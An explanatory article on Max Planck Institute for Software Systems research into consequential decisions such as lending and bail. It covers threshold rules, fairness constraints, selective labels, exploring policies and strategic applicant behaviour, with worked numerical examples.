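# Max Planck Institute for Software Systems research on consequential decisions, strategic behavior and counterfactual explanations

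## When a simple cut-off stops being the best decision rule

A consequential decision is one that significantly affects the person it concerns. Examples include whether a bank grants a loan, a judge grants bail or a firm hires an applicant. Predictive models now inform many such decisions, and the usual approach is to predict how each person will turn out and accept everyone above a cut-off. Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), a research institute in Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken, Germany, has written three linked papers with various co-authors on what goes wrong with this approach. A bank's data depend on whom it accepted before, and applicants who find out what the bank wants will change what they show it.

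### A loan with a break-even rate of 0.7

A bank knows certain features x of each loan applicant, such as salary, education and credit history. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. The outcome probability P(y=1|x) is the chance that an applicant with features x repays. Under a decision policy π, that applicant gets the loan with probability π(x).

The bank also has a break-even rate, γ, the outcome probability at which a loan neither gains nor loses. Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, describe γ as the cost of a loan in units of repaid loans. Set it at 0.7. A repaid loan then brings in 1 and costs 0.7, for a gain of 0.3, and a default loses 0.7. An applicant who repays with probability 0.8 is worth 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 = +0.1. One who repays with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1.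 In general an applicant with probability p is worth p(1 − γ) − (1 − p)γ, which simplifies to p − γ. (A lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 0.9.)

Utility is the bank's average profit over everyone who applies:

u(π) = E[ π(x) (P(y=1|x) − γ) ]

All three papers use this formula. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, write c for γ. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, also apply the formula to university admissions, where γ is the cost of education in units of graduates. The formula counts only the decision maker's profit, so it leaves out how a refusal affects the applicant and how a default affects the borrower.

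The formula has a separate term for each kind of applicant, so the bank can set each π(x) independently. Where P(y=1|x) − γ is positive, a higher chance of acceptance means more profit, so the best π(x) is 1. Where it is negative, the best π(x) is 0, and where it is zero, the choice makes no difference. The best policy is therefore a threshold rule that accepts exactly those applicants whose outcome probability reaches the cut-off, here 0.7. Randomising gains the bank nothing, because accepting a profitable applicant half the time earns half the expected profit. Suppose there are 100 applicants, half at 0.8 and half at 0.6. On average, the bank earns nothing by lending to everybody or by tossing a coin for each applicant, and earns 5 by lending only to the better half.

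Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) originally made this argument about bail, with the signs reversed, in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. There, y = 1 means that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, the policy selects people to detain, and the constant is the cost of a detention in units of crimes prevented. They call the quantity "immediate" utility because it leaves out long-term and systemic effects.

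### What a fairness requirement changes

Suppose the bank must also meet demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Five people apply from group A, with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5. Five apply from group B, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.65, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A single cut-off at 0.7 accepts three people from A and one from B, which earns 0.45 but violates parity. Accepting one person from each group earns 0.30, accepting two from each earns 0.35, and accepting three from each earns 0.30, so the bank does best under parity by accepting two from each.

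Whatever number it chooses, the bank should take the strongest applicants in each group, because replacing one with a weaker applicant loses money without changing the group's rate. The best rule is therefore still a cut-off, but it is now 0.8 for group A and 0.65 for group B, and parity costs the bank 0.10.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this in general, and also under a requirement called predictive equality, which says that the groups must have the same false positive rate. For bail, the rule must detain an equal share of each group's harmless defendants, those who would commit no violent crime if released. The proof for predictive equality starts with any rule that detains some low-risk people in a group while releasing some high-risk ones. Releasing a person with a 0.1 risk of offending lowers the expected number of innocent people in jail by 0.9, while detaining a person with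 a 0.6 risk raises it by only 0.4. One release therefore makes room for more than two such detentions at the same false positive rate. Because the expected number of innocent people in jail stays the same, the net increase in detainees consists, in expectation, entirely of people who would have offended. Any rule other than a cut-off within each group can be improved by a swap of this sort. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) restates the result for other common fairness requirements, including equality of opportunity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions among people who would turn out well.

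The theorem assumes that applicants' risks cover the whole range from 0 to 1, with no large group at any single value. If many applicants had exactly the same risk, the bank might have to accept half of them by lottery to equalise the rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider the assumption mild because a tiny amount of smoothing makes it true. But real scores do group people at single values. COMPAS, the risk score that courts used in their Florida data, runs from 1 to 10.

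Those data cover 3,377 defendants in Broward County. With 30% of defendants detained, setting cut-offs to equalize detention rates between black and white defendants would lead to an estimated 9% more violent crime by released defendants than the best unconstrained rule. Equalizing false positive rates would lead to an estimated 7% more. The unconstrained rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

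The newest version of the theorem, in Wilms and Heitz's *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), covers a much wider range of fairness measures and identifies the best possible trade-offs between utility and fairness over all decision rules. Group-specific cut-offs are again optimal, but some measures require an upper cut-off, so that the bank rejects its safest applicants. Earlier work had already found such cases for one requirement, equal repayment rates among the people accepted. Suppose group A has two applicants, with repayment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and group B has one, at 0.8. The only way to lend to both groups and match their expected repayment rates is to refuse the applicant at 0.9. This looks like a good reason to be wary of that requirement, but the best rule is still a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz also still take the population as given.

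### Three conditions that practice often violates

Gomez-Rodriguez goes through the derivation in a lecture, *Human-Centric Machine Learning*, and then asks whether the matter ends there. It does not, because the result needs three conditions:

1. The predictive model is perfect.
2. The distribution of features and outcomes does not depend on the policy.
3. People do not act strategically to improve their own chances.

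A perfect model here is one that gives the correct probabilities of repayment, so one in five of the applicants at 0.8 will still default. An error in a probability hurts the bank only when it puts an applicant on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the model gives 0.65 to an applicant whose true probability is 0.8, the bank refuses a loan worth 0.1. If the model gives 0.95, the bank lends, as it would have done anyway. A model can therefore become more accurate on average without increasing the bank's profit, and a small error near 0.7 can make the bank lose money. Kilbertus and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Woodworth and co-authors that applying cut-offs to even slightly imperfect predictions can lead to decisions that are far from optimal.

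In lending, the data depend on the policy because a bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels. The lecture contrasts this with diagnosis, where whether a patient has a disease does not depend on what the doctor decides. Bail decisions also have the problem, and even the Broward County figures are subject to it. Those figures include only defendants who were arrested for a violent crime within two years, or who spent two years outside a correctional facility without such an arrest. Someone who was in jail for the whole period could not appear in the data.

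Strategic behaviour invalidates a different step of the derivation. The bank could set each π(x) separately because the number of applicants with features x did not depend on the policy. Once people know the policy and can change their features in response, the chance of approval for one set of features affects how many applicants have another, so the bank can no longer maximise the sum term by term. It may do better to refuse some applicants who would have been profitable, if that leads them to change their features and become even more profitable.

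### Which paper drops which condition, and who wrote them

Kilbertus and colleagues drop both the perfect model and the independence of data and policy, because in their setting the model is imperfect largely because the data depend on the policy. They still assume that applicants do not respond strategically. Tsirtsis and colleagues drop that assumption. In their setting, the bank publishes its policy, and each person makes a best response, the change of features that maximizes the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the change. The distribution of features then shifts with the policy, so part of the independence condition also fails, but the model is still assumed to be perfect. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also assume that people are strategic, but in their setting the bank does not reveal its policy. A rejected person receives only a counterfactual explanation, a statement of features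 with which the bank would have accepted them. None of the three papers drops all the conditions, though for a real bank they all fail at once.

Although Gomez-Rodriguez, the common author, was at MPI-SWS, the work did not come only from that institute. His four co-authors on the selective-labels paper, Niki Kilbertus, Bernhard Schölkopf, Krikamol Muandet and Isabel Valera, were at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and Kilbertus was also at the University of Cambridge. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2020) published the conference version, also titled *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, at AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, in August 2020.

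The paper on published policies took longer. It began as a 2019 preprint, and Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues (2024) published it in *Management Science* under the same title, *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*. By then Stratis Tsirtsis, Adish Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez listed MPI-SWS as their affiliation, Schölkopf the Tübingen institute, Behzad Tabibian the Berlin company Reasonal and Moein Khajehnejad Monash University in Melbourne. The paper is also cited as "Khajehnejad et al." and "Tabibian et al." because the order of the names changed between versions. The explanations paper, from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, has two authors, both then at MPI-SWS.

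Gomez-Rodriguez is still there. His *Professional Experience* page at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems dates his arrival to November 2014 and records two grants from the European Research Council, in 2020 and 2024. Most of the others have moved or changed posts:

- Kilbertus leads a group at Helmholtz AI and has been a professor at TU Munich since 2021, according to Helmholtz Munich's profile of Niki Kilbertus.
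- Muandet is at the German research centre CISPA, where he recently received tenure, as Theobald (2026) reports in *Krikamol Muandet Successfully Completes His Tenure Review*.
- Valera is a full professor at Saarland University and adjunct faculty at MPI-SWS, by Isabel Valera's own page.
- Schölkopf remains a director in Tübingen, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has announced his election to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.
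- Tsirtsis is a postdoctoral researcher at the Hasso Plattner Institute, in the group of Sandra Wachter, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's profile of Stratis Tsirtsis. Wachter is a co-author of one of the articles that introduced counterfactual explanations.

### The positions they argue against

In the older view of strategic behaviour, people respond to a model by gaming it, changing their features but not the true outcome, and a good model should resist this. Tsirtsis and colleagues call it "overly pessimistic" to see all such effort as gaming, and want policies that steer it towards improvement, where the outcome gets better too. The lecture gives an example of each. A software company that publishes its recruiting exercises gets applicants who have practised those exercises but are not necessarily better employees. An insurer that reveals it counts speeding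 tickets may get drivers who slow down. Both strategic papers assume that P(y=1|x) stays fixed when people change their features, so anyone who reaches better features also becomes more likely to have a good outcome. This assumption excludes gaming from the model without showing that gaming is rare.

The opposing view is that a decision maker should predict as accurately as possible and decide afterwards. Kilbertus and colleagues attribute a careful version of this view to Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) and Rambachan and co-authors (2020), who would train the model for accuracy alone and consider fairness only when choosing the decision rule. Kilbertus and colleagues object that this two-stage argument does not account for selective labels. They want to learn the policy directly, judging it by the utility it would produce in use. In a footnote, they explain that by "learning to predict"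 they mean plain point predictions fitted to whatever labels exist, and concede that a predictor that modelled the missing data, or its own uncertainty, might not have the same problem.

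## Learning from data that exist only for accepted people

Kilbertus and colleagues show that a bank with a bad cut-off for lending can fail to correct it, however many loans it makes, because its repayment records cover only the people it accepted. This can happen even if the bank refits its model to those records and moves the cut-off as it sees who repays.

Let π₀ be the policy in force while the bank gathers its data. The records then follow what the paper calls the distribution induced by π₀:

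P_π₀(x, y) ∝ P(y|x) π₀(x) P(x)

Each kind of applicant appears in the records in proportion to how common it is and how often the bank accepts it. If two kinds are equally common and the bank accepts 90% of one and 10% of the other, nine out of ten of their records will concern the first kind. The repayment rate within each kind is still right, because P(y|x) enters the formula unchanged. But under a threshold rule, π₀(x) is 0 for everyone below the cut-off, so the bank has no repayment records for them.

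### Why retraining can leave a bad cut-off in place

Suppose a bank has three kinds of applicant, who repay with probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5, and the break-even rate γ is still 0.7. The bank has lent only to the first kind. On its records, accepting only the first kind, accepting the first two kinds and accepting everyone all earn 0.2 per loan, because the records contain only applicants of the first kind. If the bank actually lent to the others, it would gain 0.05 on average from each applicant of the second kind and lose 0.2 on each of the third.

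Proposition 1 in the paper generalizes this. If the old policy rejects a group of profitable applicants, then at least one of the rules that score best on the recorded data is worse than the best rule for the population. The proof uses a rule that accepts nobody whom the old policy rejected. Such a rule can tie for the best score because decisions about rejected people do not affect the score. The proposition does not show that a learning algorithm will choose this rule, and a model that happens to extrapolate well could still find the right cut-off. But the bank would have trouble telling which of the two it had, because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, tests on the available data measure a model's error only among accepted people.

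Proposition 2 concerns a bank that starts out too strict and repeatedly retrains its rule. An update is "non-exploring" if the new rule also rejects everyone the old rule rejected. A bank that makes only non-exploring updates never reaches the best rule. More generally, if the update at step t is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ, the chance that the bank still has the wrong rule is at least 1 minus the sum of the δs. If each of 200 updates has a 0.1% chance of accepting someone the previous rule rejected, the bank has about an 80% chance or more of still being wrong.

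It is less clear how often real updates are non-exploring. Kilbertus and colleagues point to algorithms such as gradient boosted trees, which change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. A bank that lends only to people who are certain to repay records no errors, so it never changes its rule. (The paper's corollary requires a policy that makes no errors in the whole population. Without fairness constraints, such a policy would already be the best one, so the condition makes sense only if it covers accepted people alone.) The only errors ordinary lenders can record are defaults, which give them a reason to tighten their rules. A fitted curve may still become more lenient by extrapolation, so a bank can get stuck as the result describes, but not every bank will.

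### A simulated bank with FICO scores

The paper illustrates the trap with FICO scores, a type of US credit score. A hypothetical new bank knows the scores of its applicants, 80% of them white and 20% black, but not how scores relate to repayment. It picks an initial cut-off between 500 and 800, lends to applicants who score above it, fits a logistic regression to their repayments, and then lends to anyone whose predicted probability of repayment exceeds 0.7. For each initial cut-off, the researchers sampled 10,000 scores and evaluated the learned rule on a million simulated applicants.

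Initial cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless rules. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules, with smaller violations of demographic parity than the most profitable rule. The high cut-offs also produced parity, but a rule that accepts almost everyone or almost no one achieves parity trivially. A model fitted only to high scores has to extrapolate to lower ones. The authors attribute the failure to the model's poor fit and say that more data would not have helped.

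One remedy is to start with a low cut-off. If it is below the best cut-off, the bank rejects only unprofitable people, but it cannot tell from its records whether it has started low enough. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that, by Proposition 1, it does not matter how low the bank starts if its decisions stay deterministic. That claim is stronger than the proposition supports.

### Giving every kind of applicant a chance

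If the bank tossed a coin for each applicant, the induced distribution would equal the true one. The authors consider this unacceptable because it would be costly for a lender and, in court, would mean "releasing defendants by a coin flip". It is enough for the policy to be exploring, a much weaker condition under which every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, however small.

The bank then corrects for the uneven chances of acceptance by inverse weighting, dividing each gain or loss by the probability with which it accepted that person. Suppose 100 applicants would each repay with probability 0.8, and the policy accepts one in ten. It accepts 10, of whom 8 repay. The recorded profit is 8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1, and dividing by 0.1 gives 10. That is 0.1 per applicant, the true average value of lending to all 100.

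This is exact only if the average is taken over all applicants. The paper's formula averages over accepted people, which here gives 10/10 = 1, too large by a factor of one over the acceptance rate. The factor is the same for every candidate policy, so it does not change which one looks most profitable, but it does change how heavily a fairness penalty weighs against profit. If the bank also averages this way within each group, and the old policy accepted the groups at different rates, it gets the parity gap wrong.

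Proposition 4 shows that, with these weights, a bank can use only data from an exploring policy to find exploring policies whose value is arbitrarily close to that of the best rule. The proof uses policies that accept everyone the best rule accepts and accept everyone else with probability 1/n. If those other applicants are worth −0.1 each, accepting them with probability 1/20 lowers the average value by 0.005 per such applicant. A larger n reduces this loss but also produces fewer records about them. This does not affect the proposition, which uses exact averages.

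### Training the policy in rounds

The paper's algorithm searches for a good policy by gradient ascent, meaning many small changes that each raise the estimated objective. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current policy decides on a batch of applicants, drawing each decision with probability π(x).
2. The bank records the features and outcomes of those it accepted.
3. From small samples of these records, with inverse weights, it estimates how a slight change in the policy's parameters would affect the objective.
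4. It adjusts the parameters many times in this way, and the new policy takes over.

A repaid loan raises the chance of acceptance for similar applicants, and a default lowers it. The objective is utility minus (λ/2) times the squared difference between the groups' acceptance rates, so setting λ to zero removes the penalty for unequal rates.

The authors try two kinds of policy. A logistic policy computes a weighted sum, a, of an applicant's features and accepts the applicant with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is 0.73 for a = 1 and 0.12 for a = −2. A semi-logistic policy always accepts applicants with a ≥ 0 and uses the same formula for the rest. It is meant for settings such as lending, where refusing people predicted to repay would be wasteful for the bank and hard to justify to the applicants.

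Inverse weighting makes estimates vary widely when they depend on a few records of people the old policy was unlikely to accept. If the policy accepted someone with probability 0.01, that person's record counts a hundred times, so a repaid loan adds 30 to the estimated profit and a default subtracts 70. The method reduces this problem by updating the policy in rounds and, in one version, by pooling data from all earlier policies. The paper also suggests using known techniques, such as capping the weights.

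In *Don't Throw It Away!* (2022), Rateike, Majumdar, Valera and colleagues object that the earlier method can give the same person very different decisions depending on the random start of training or the round in which the person applies. Their alternative keeps the exploring policies but also learns from the features of rejected applicants, which the bank already has, so it relies less on inverse weights. In their tests, which included COMPAS and credit data, learning was more stable and reached higher utility and fairness.

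### Synthetic and COMPAS tests

Kilbertus and colleagues first tested their policies on invented populations with one score and two groups. In the first population, the chance of a good outcome rose steadily with the score. The exploring policies found the best cut-off, while the threshold rules, retrained after every round, stayed above it. In the second, the chance rose above γ, dipped below it and rose again, leaving two separate ranges of scores worth accepting. No policy tested could represent both ranges exactly. The exploring policies found the best single cut-off, while the threshold rules settled around a score of 5 and missed the lower range, from which they never received data. In this second population, higher profit came with larger parity gaps.

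The test on real data used the COMPAS records from Broward County, with rearrest within two years as the outcome. Each policy ran for 200 steps and decided on 4,096 people per step, drawn repeatedly from the same records. The threshold rule did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies then overtook it. After step 100, when each policy had made about 400,000 decisions, the exploring policies were also ahead in accumulated utility, which includes their losses while learning. Their parity gaps were smaller too, even with the penalty λ at zero. With a large enough penalty they reached full parity, but their utility was lower.

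The researchers caution that they treated the COMPAS data as the truth, although those data probably suffer from selective labels themselves. Only deploying the policies would show how well they perform on the real population. The experiments also began under favorable conditions, because the initial models were trained on 500 randomly drawn people with known outcomes. A court or bank would have such a sample only if it had already accepted people at random.

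### Whether prediction and decision can stay separate

The paper uses its result to argue for moving from "learning to predict" to "learning to decide". Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue for a rival view in *Algorithmic Fairness*, that fairness should enter only at the decision stage. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) derive this view from a social welfare function in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. A predictor summarizes the information in the data, and a planner who cares about equality has no more reason to discard information than one who does not. Their result holds even when the recorded outcomes are biased against one group, as long as they carry some signal.

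They take the data as given. In their hiring example, the employer trains on the résumés and performance reviews of its employees, all of whom it chose to hire. The employer can use the theorem to decide how to use the data it has, but not to decide whom to hire so that next year's data are better. Kilbertus and colleagues have the stronger argument on that second question.

But their experiments do not establish that the bank must learn the policy directly, because they compare exploring policies trained for utility with threshold rules trained for prediction, which changes two things at once. They do not test an ordinary predictor trained on data from an exploring policy. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) come close to this test in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. An insurer learns whether a claim is fraudulent only if it investigates, and insurers usually investigate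 the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In simulations, this practice could keep the model from ever learning the true pattern. Selecting claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, appeared to fix the problem. The model was still an ordinary predictive regression, which the insurer updated as if past results had not affected which claims it selected.

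So exploration seems to account for most of the improvement, at least when the predictive model has the right form. When the form is wrong, as in the population with two profitable ranges, training for utility has a separate advantage because it uses the model's limited flexibility to get decisions right.

### Deciding loans and bail partly by chance

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that society may not accept every exploring policy, and that criminal justice in particular calls for a wider debate. Lee, Padh and colleagues, including Kilbertus, explain the objections in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026). Two people with similar features can get different decisions by chance, which by some criteria could breach European non-discrimination law. Customers may find the process unfair even where it is legal, and how fair a random procedure seems depends partly on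 how familiar it is. Exploration also takes time to pay off, so an institution that makes few decisions may take the losses and never see the benefit.

The semi-logistic policy partly addresses this problem, since nobody the model favors is rejected by chance. Below the model's threshold, similar people still get different decisions. Replacing the lottery with a fixed schedule would not help much. Kilbertus and colleagues note that accepting "every n-th" applicant could also count as exploring, but a person's place in the queue would then decide the outcome, which is no less arbitrary. Bail is a harder case than lending because a mistaken release can harm someone who had no part in the decision.

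A strict cut-off also harms people, and the harm is harder to detect because a bank that wrongly rejects a whole group never sees the repayments that would reveal its mistake. Lee and colleagues argue that this harm falls most on groups with a history of exclusion, about whom lenders have the least data, and that these people should not bear the burden of the model's uncertainty. They propose exploring in proportion to that uncertainty, and in their simulations this could improve fairness measures without sacrificing utility. Their approach uses randomness better than the logistic policy, which depends only on the score and so keeps accepting some applicants whose repayment rate the bank already knows to be 0.6.

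*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits the cost of exploration directly by having a lender depart from its model's recommendations only within bounds. But some applicants still get loans when similar applicants do not.

### Whether the data have to come from chance decisions

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out a simple case in which a predictor that accounts for its own uncertainty avoids the trap, as Kilbertus and colleagues had conceded it might. Wei also counts the cost of decisions made while learning, which Kilbertus and colleagues' 2020 objective leaves out. In this case, all applicants look alike, and the bank does not know their common repayment rate. If the bank values early profits more than late ones, its best policy involves no randomness. It lends to everyone as long as the prospect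 of learning something profitable outweighs the expected loss. Once it no longer does, the bank stops lending permanently.

The cut-off is therefore lenient at first and stricter later. With γ at 0.7 and future profits discounted by 1% per applicant, a bank that has seen 2 repayments out of 3 should keep lending, because the true rate could easily be above 0.7. A bank that has seen 670 out of 1,000 should stop. If the bank instead cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the theorem says it should always keep a positive chance of acceptance, which may be a chance of 1. However, Wei's model has no features, so every loan is informative about every applicant, which is not true for a real bank.

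*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) takes another approach, using the fact that some past decision makers are stricter than others. If two loan officers see comparable applicants, the lenient officer's records include outcomes for some applicants whom the strict one would have rejected. Under certain conditions, this variation in strictness determines a classifier's error rate exactly, and otherwise it gives bounds. The method cannot supply outcomes for people whom every officer turned away.

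When the data come from past human decisions, the recorded features may not explain who was released, because a judge may react to something in the courtroom that never enters the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only if the recorded features account for the selection and there is enough overlap, meaning that every kind of person has a real chance of release. Where judges use unrecorded information, it provides bounds for certain measures of error. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the issue because in their setting the algorithm makes the decisions and its acceptance probabilities are known.

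*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead predicts the missing outcomes and includes a margin for prediction error. In three partly simulated environments, the method's results came close to those of an agent that knew every outcome. The method still learns by trying out policies, which its authors admit may be infeasible when the stakes are high.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) challenges randomization most directly. It keeps a fixed cut-off and lets the population change in response to the model. Retraining on accepted people alone can again go as wrong as the model's range allows, even if nobody responds to the model. To address this, the paper assumes that repayment probabilities change only gradually from one kind of applicant to the next. If accepted applicants repay with probability 0.75, and the probability can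 change by at most 0.15 per unit of distance, then a rejected applicant one unit away must have a repayment probability between 0.60 and 0.90. The model trains on real outcomes for accepted people and on a near-worst case within these bounds for the rest.

In a simulated lending market based on FICO data, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. After 400 rounds, the average bounds for rejected applicants were 0.16 and 0.24, far below the acceptance cut-off of 0.5, so on average the bank had good grounds for rejecting them. Misjudging the maximum rate of change by 50% in either direction made no visible difference to the model's loss. But the bank cannot learn that rate from records of accepted people alone. When Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from data, they use a small group of applicants accepted at random.

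## Publishing a decision policy that people can adapt to

Now suppose the bank knows how likely each kind of applicant is to repay, and it publishes its policy. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the bank can then benefit from applicants' reactions, because a well-chosen policy gives people a reason to become better borrowers. Such a policy may turn away people who are already profitable, or accept them by lottery. The bank earns the extra profit only if people's efforts change how they repay, and it cannot tell from its past records whether they do.

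### The bank moves first

Economists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a strategy, and followers see it before choosing their own. Here the bank commits to π, and an applicant with features x picks the features x′ that maximize

π(x′) − c(x, x′)

The cost of change c(x, x′) is on the same scale as the chance of acceptance. A change that costs 0.3 has to raise that chance by at least 30 percentage points to be worthwhile, and no applicant makes a change that costs more than 1. An indifferent applicant chooses the features with the higher repayment probability.

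These best responses produce a new population, in which a share P(x′|π) of people has features x′. The bank's utility becomes

u(π) = Σ P(x′|π) π(x′) (P(y=1|x′) − γ)

with the sum running over all feature values. The shares of applicants now depend on the policy, while the repayment probabilities stay fixed.

### Three groups and a lottery

The paper's example has a break-even rate of 0.1 and three groups of applicants. The first group is 10% of the population and always repays. The second is 40% and repays with probability 0.7, and the third is 50% and repays with probability 0.4. Moving up one group costs 0.3, jumping from the third to the first costs 1.2, and moving down is free. These inputs give the following totals.

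All three groups are profitable, so a bank that ignored how people react to its policy would accept everyone. Nobody would then have a reason to move, and the average profit would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.48.

The bank does better by refusing the third group. Its members can then guarantee themselves a loan by moving to the second group for 0.3, so they all move, and the bank earns 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63. No other deterministic policy earns as much. If the bank accepted only the first group, the second group would move into it but the third could not, and profit would be 0.45.

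A lottery gets both groups to move. The bank always accepts the first group, accepts the second with probability 0.7 and never accepts the third. Members of the second group have a 0.7 chance if they stay and net 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if they move up, so the tie-breaking rule sends them up. Members of the third group net 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by moving to the second. Profit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66, the highest any policy can reach here. The bank randomizes to draw the third group into the second while still giving the second group's original members a reason to leave. It learns nothing from this lottery, unlike those in the selective-labels work.

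This result is sensitive to the exact cost of moving between groups. If moving from the second group to the first costs 0.31, the second group stays where it is and profit falls to 0.468, less than the bank would earn by accepting everyone. Accepting the second group with probability 0.65 gives up little profit, earning 0.645, and works for any cost up to 0.35. The example also requires the jump from the third group to the first to cost twice as much as two single steps. If people could move up in stages for a total of 0.6, the bank would accept only the first group, everyone would end up there, and profit would be 0.9.

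### What if the bank does not know the costs?

A bank that wants to calculate such a policy has to know how hard each change is for people to make. Tang, Ho and Liu (2021), in *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*, drop this requirement. Their example is a teacher who grades exams and homework. Students can study, which raises both scores, or copy homework, which raises only the homework score. They may also have options the teacher has not thought of, such as hiring a tutor. Tang and colleagues judge a grading rule by its worst result over every set of options that includes the known ones. They prove that some linear rule, which adds up weighted features, does at least as well as any other rule by this standard. Because this standard considers only the worst case, the rule may be much less profitable than others in ordinary cases.

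A planner can also learn by experiment how people respond to a policy. In *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020), a planner announces how likely people with given features are to receive something, such as a shop's coupon, without knowing what those people are trying to maximize. The later journal version proposes a sequence of experiments that converges to the best rule. Other researchers ran an incentivized field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya to measure what it cost them to change their behavior. Decision rules that took those costs into account performed better when people adapted to them.

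### Why the general problem is hard

Even when the bank knows the costs, it has to choose all its acceptance probabilities together, and Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of feature values.

The proof turns SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, into a lending problem. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of feature values, with costs and profits set so that the bank earns most by accepting exactly one of the two. Each condition becomes a small group of applicants who can move for free to any feature value that would make the condition true. The bank profits from all these groups only if its choices satisfy every condition, so a bank that could always find the best policy could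 also solve SAT.

The construction relies on unusual costs, with moves that are free for one group and impossible for another. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore study a more regular case, which they call outcome monotonic costs, where reaching a higher repayment probability always costs more and moving to an equal or lower one costs nothing. With these costs, at least one optimal policy never gives a person with a higher repayment probability a lower chance of acceptance.

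The search narrows further if costs are also additive, meaning that a large move costs the sum of its steps. When the groups are ranked from best to worst, the top group gets a chance of 1 if it is profitable. For each profitable group below it, the search has only two values to consider. One is the same chance as the group above, and the other is that chance minus the cost of moving up one place, or zero if that is negative. Unprofitable groups get zero. A group with the same chance as the one above is "blocking", because its members gain nothing by moving up and people climbing from below stop there too. With the lower chance, members are indifferent and so move up.

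To see how this works, change the cost of moving from the third group to the second to 1.1, so that the full jump costs 1.4. There are now four policies to compare:

| Chance for groups one, two and three | Average profit |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.48 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.45 |
| 1, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.555 |

Improving would cost members of the third group more than they would gain, so the bank makes what profit it can from them as they are. It can accept at most 70% of them, because above that rate members of the second group would move down at no cost instead of up. A lottery can therefore increase the bank's profit even without the unusual jump cost of the original example.

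Each extra profitable group doubles the number of candidates, so 20 groups give 524,288. The paper's dynamic programming algorithm avoids checking them all by solving shorter stretches of the ranking first and reusing the answers. When it makes a group blocking, it takes the policy already found for the groups below and lowers all its probabilities to fit. If a group's probability would fall below zero, that group becomes blocking and gets the last lowered value that was not negative. If the lowering changes what anyone does, the algorithm runs another round, starting from the last blocking group before the values would have turned negative. Its running time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of feature values. The algorithm is a heuristic that often finds the best policy, but nobody has proved how far off it can be when it does not.

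### When the better applicants get the worse odds

When costs are less orderly, the best policy can look perverse. Suppose the three groups are the same as before and moving from the second to the first still costs 0.3, but moving up from the third costs at least 1.1 and moving down from the second costs 0.7. The best policy always accepts the first and third groups but accepts the second with a probability of at most 0.7, possibly zero. The second group then moves up and the third stays where it is, so profit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, compared with 0.48 for accepting everyone.

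A bank would have trouble publicly defending a policy that lends to people who repay 40% of the time but refuses people who repay 70% of the time. In the model, nobody is refused, because everyone in the second group changes their features. But the model assumes that people with the same features face the same costs of changing them, and a real applicant who found the change too difficult would lose the loan.

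For general costs, the paper offers an iterative algorithm that starts by refusing everyone. It takes one feature value at a time, holds the rest of the policy fixed, and finds the most profitable acceptance probability. It only needs to check 0, 1 and the probabilities at which some group becomes indifferent. The algorithm stops when a full pass changes nothing. Since every change raises profit, it cannot return to an earlier policy, but it can stop at a policy that could be improved only by changing two or more probabilities at once.

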